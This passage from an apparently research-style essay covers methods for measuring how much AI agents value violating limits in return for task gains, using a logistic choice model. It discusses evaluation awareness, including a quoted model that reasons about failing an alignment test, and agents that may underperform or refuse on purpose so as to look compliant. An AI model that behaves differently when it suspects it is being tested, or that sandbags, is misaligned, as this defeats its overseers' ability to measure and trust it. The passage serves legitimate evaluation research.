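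The agent's preferences must also be stable enough for a shadow price to be meaningful. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested 12 models in bargaining games where rejecting an offer could pay more than accepting it. Only one model set its threshold for rejecting offers where the payoffs implied it should. Two moved theirs in the wrong direction, and three had no threshold. One of these three accepted 10 points instead of a guaranteed 40 in all 540 games. The number produced by an extension experiment with such a model would not measure how much the model values the extension.

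The offer may also change the agent's resistance, which the researchers want to measure next. If a small fine can make a prohibited act seem like something one can pay for, an agent that has seen a price for the eleventh hour may be more willing to take the hour without paying. Researchers should therefore measure resistance in separate conversations that contain no offer.

### Raising the stakes

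The third design keeps the limit and the wording of the rule fixed, leaves the limit unenforced and multiplies the value of each point by s. If the resistance stays the same, the choice model becomes

ln(P/(1 − P)) = (sλ − ρ)/τ.

The left-hand side, the log-odds of a violation, increases linearly with s, with slope λ/τ and intercept −ρ/τ. When the stakes double, the log-odds rise from −2 to 0 for agent A and from −2 to 6 for agent B. The slopes are 2 and 8, even though both agents started with the same violation rate. An extension experiment can provide τ, which converts the slope and intercept into points.

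Brennan and colleagues propose an experiment of this kind on an open-weight language model. They would vary the value of the task separately from the seriousness of the rule, and extend the stakes beyond the range used in training. They note that existing studies of conflicts between goals and rules do not isolate this effect. They have not yet reported results.

The design fails if the resistance changes with the stakes or if the agent does not take the new stakes seriously. In *Instrumental Choices*, calling a task critical left the violation rate unchanged. This could mean that the agents would not break the rule for any gain, or that the word "critical" did not change what they expected to gain. Blocking the official procedure had a large effect, which makes the second explanation more plausible for at least some of the models.

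Researchers cannot fix this simply by promising an outcome that the model says it prefers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a utility scale to the stated choices of seven models and tested whether the models did better work when an outcome they ranked higher was at stake. Work done for the higher-ranked outcome won between 47 and 57 percent of comparisons, and this rate did not reliably increase as the gap in utility grew. A more convincing way to raise the stakes is to have the eleventh hour complete more of the task, such as ten files instead of five.

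### When the model recognises the test

All three designs depend on the agent behaving as it would outside an experiment. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched their 1,680 transcripts and found 11 in which a model clearly suspected it was being tested. The model followed the rules in ten of them. In one transcript, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned, "If I violate policy, I'd fail an alignment test." The search could not detect suspicions that a model did not write down.

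An agent that passes one check for whether it suspects a test could still recognise the experiment in another way. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models and argues that different benchmarks measure different, only partly related forms of test awareness.

In the choice model, recognizing a test adds to an agent's resistance. If it adds 3 points at every level of stakes, the violation rate of agents A and B falls from 12 to 0.7 percent, but the slopes of their log-odds stay at 2 and 8. So an experiment that varies the stakes can still recover λ from agents that behave unusually well, as long as they commit some violations. The method fails if higher stakes make the test more obvious. Suppose that doubling the stakes adds 2 points to agent A's resistance because the situation now looks contrived. Its gain rises from 2 to 4 and its resistance from 4 to 6,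 so its violation rate stays at 12 percent and it appears not to respond to the stakes.

An agent that recognises the test could also refuse an extension to look undemanding. Changing an enforced limit is harder to defeat, because the agent would have to do worse on purpose when it had more time. Researchers could therefore compare what an agent will give up for an extension with how much the extension improves its score. If raising the enforced limit from ten hours to eleven raises agent B's score by 8 points, but the agent will not give up even 1 point for the extra hour, it may have recognised the test, misjudged the value of the hour, endorsed the ten-hour limit or found an easier way round it.
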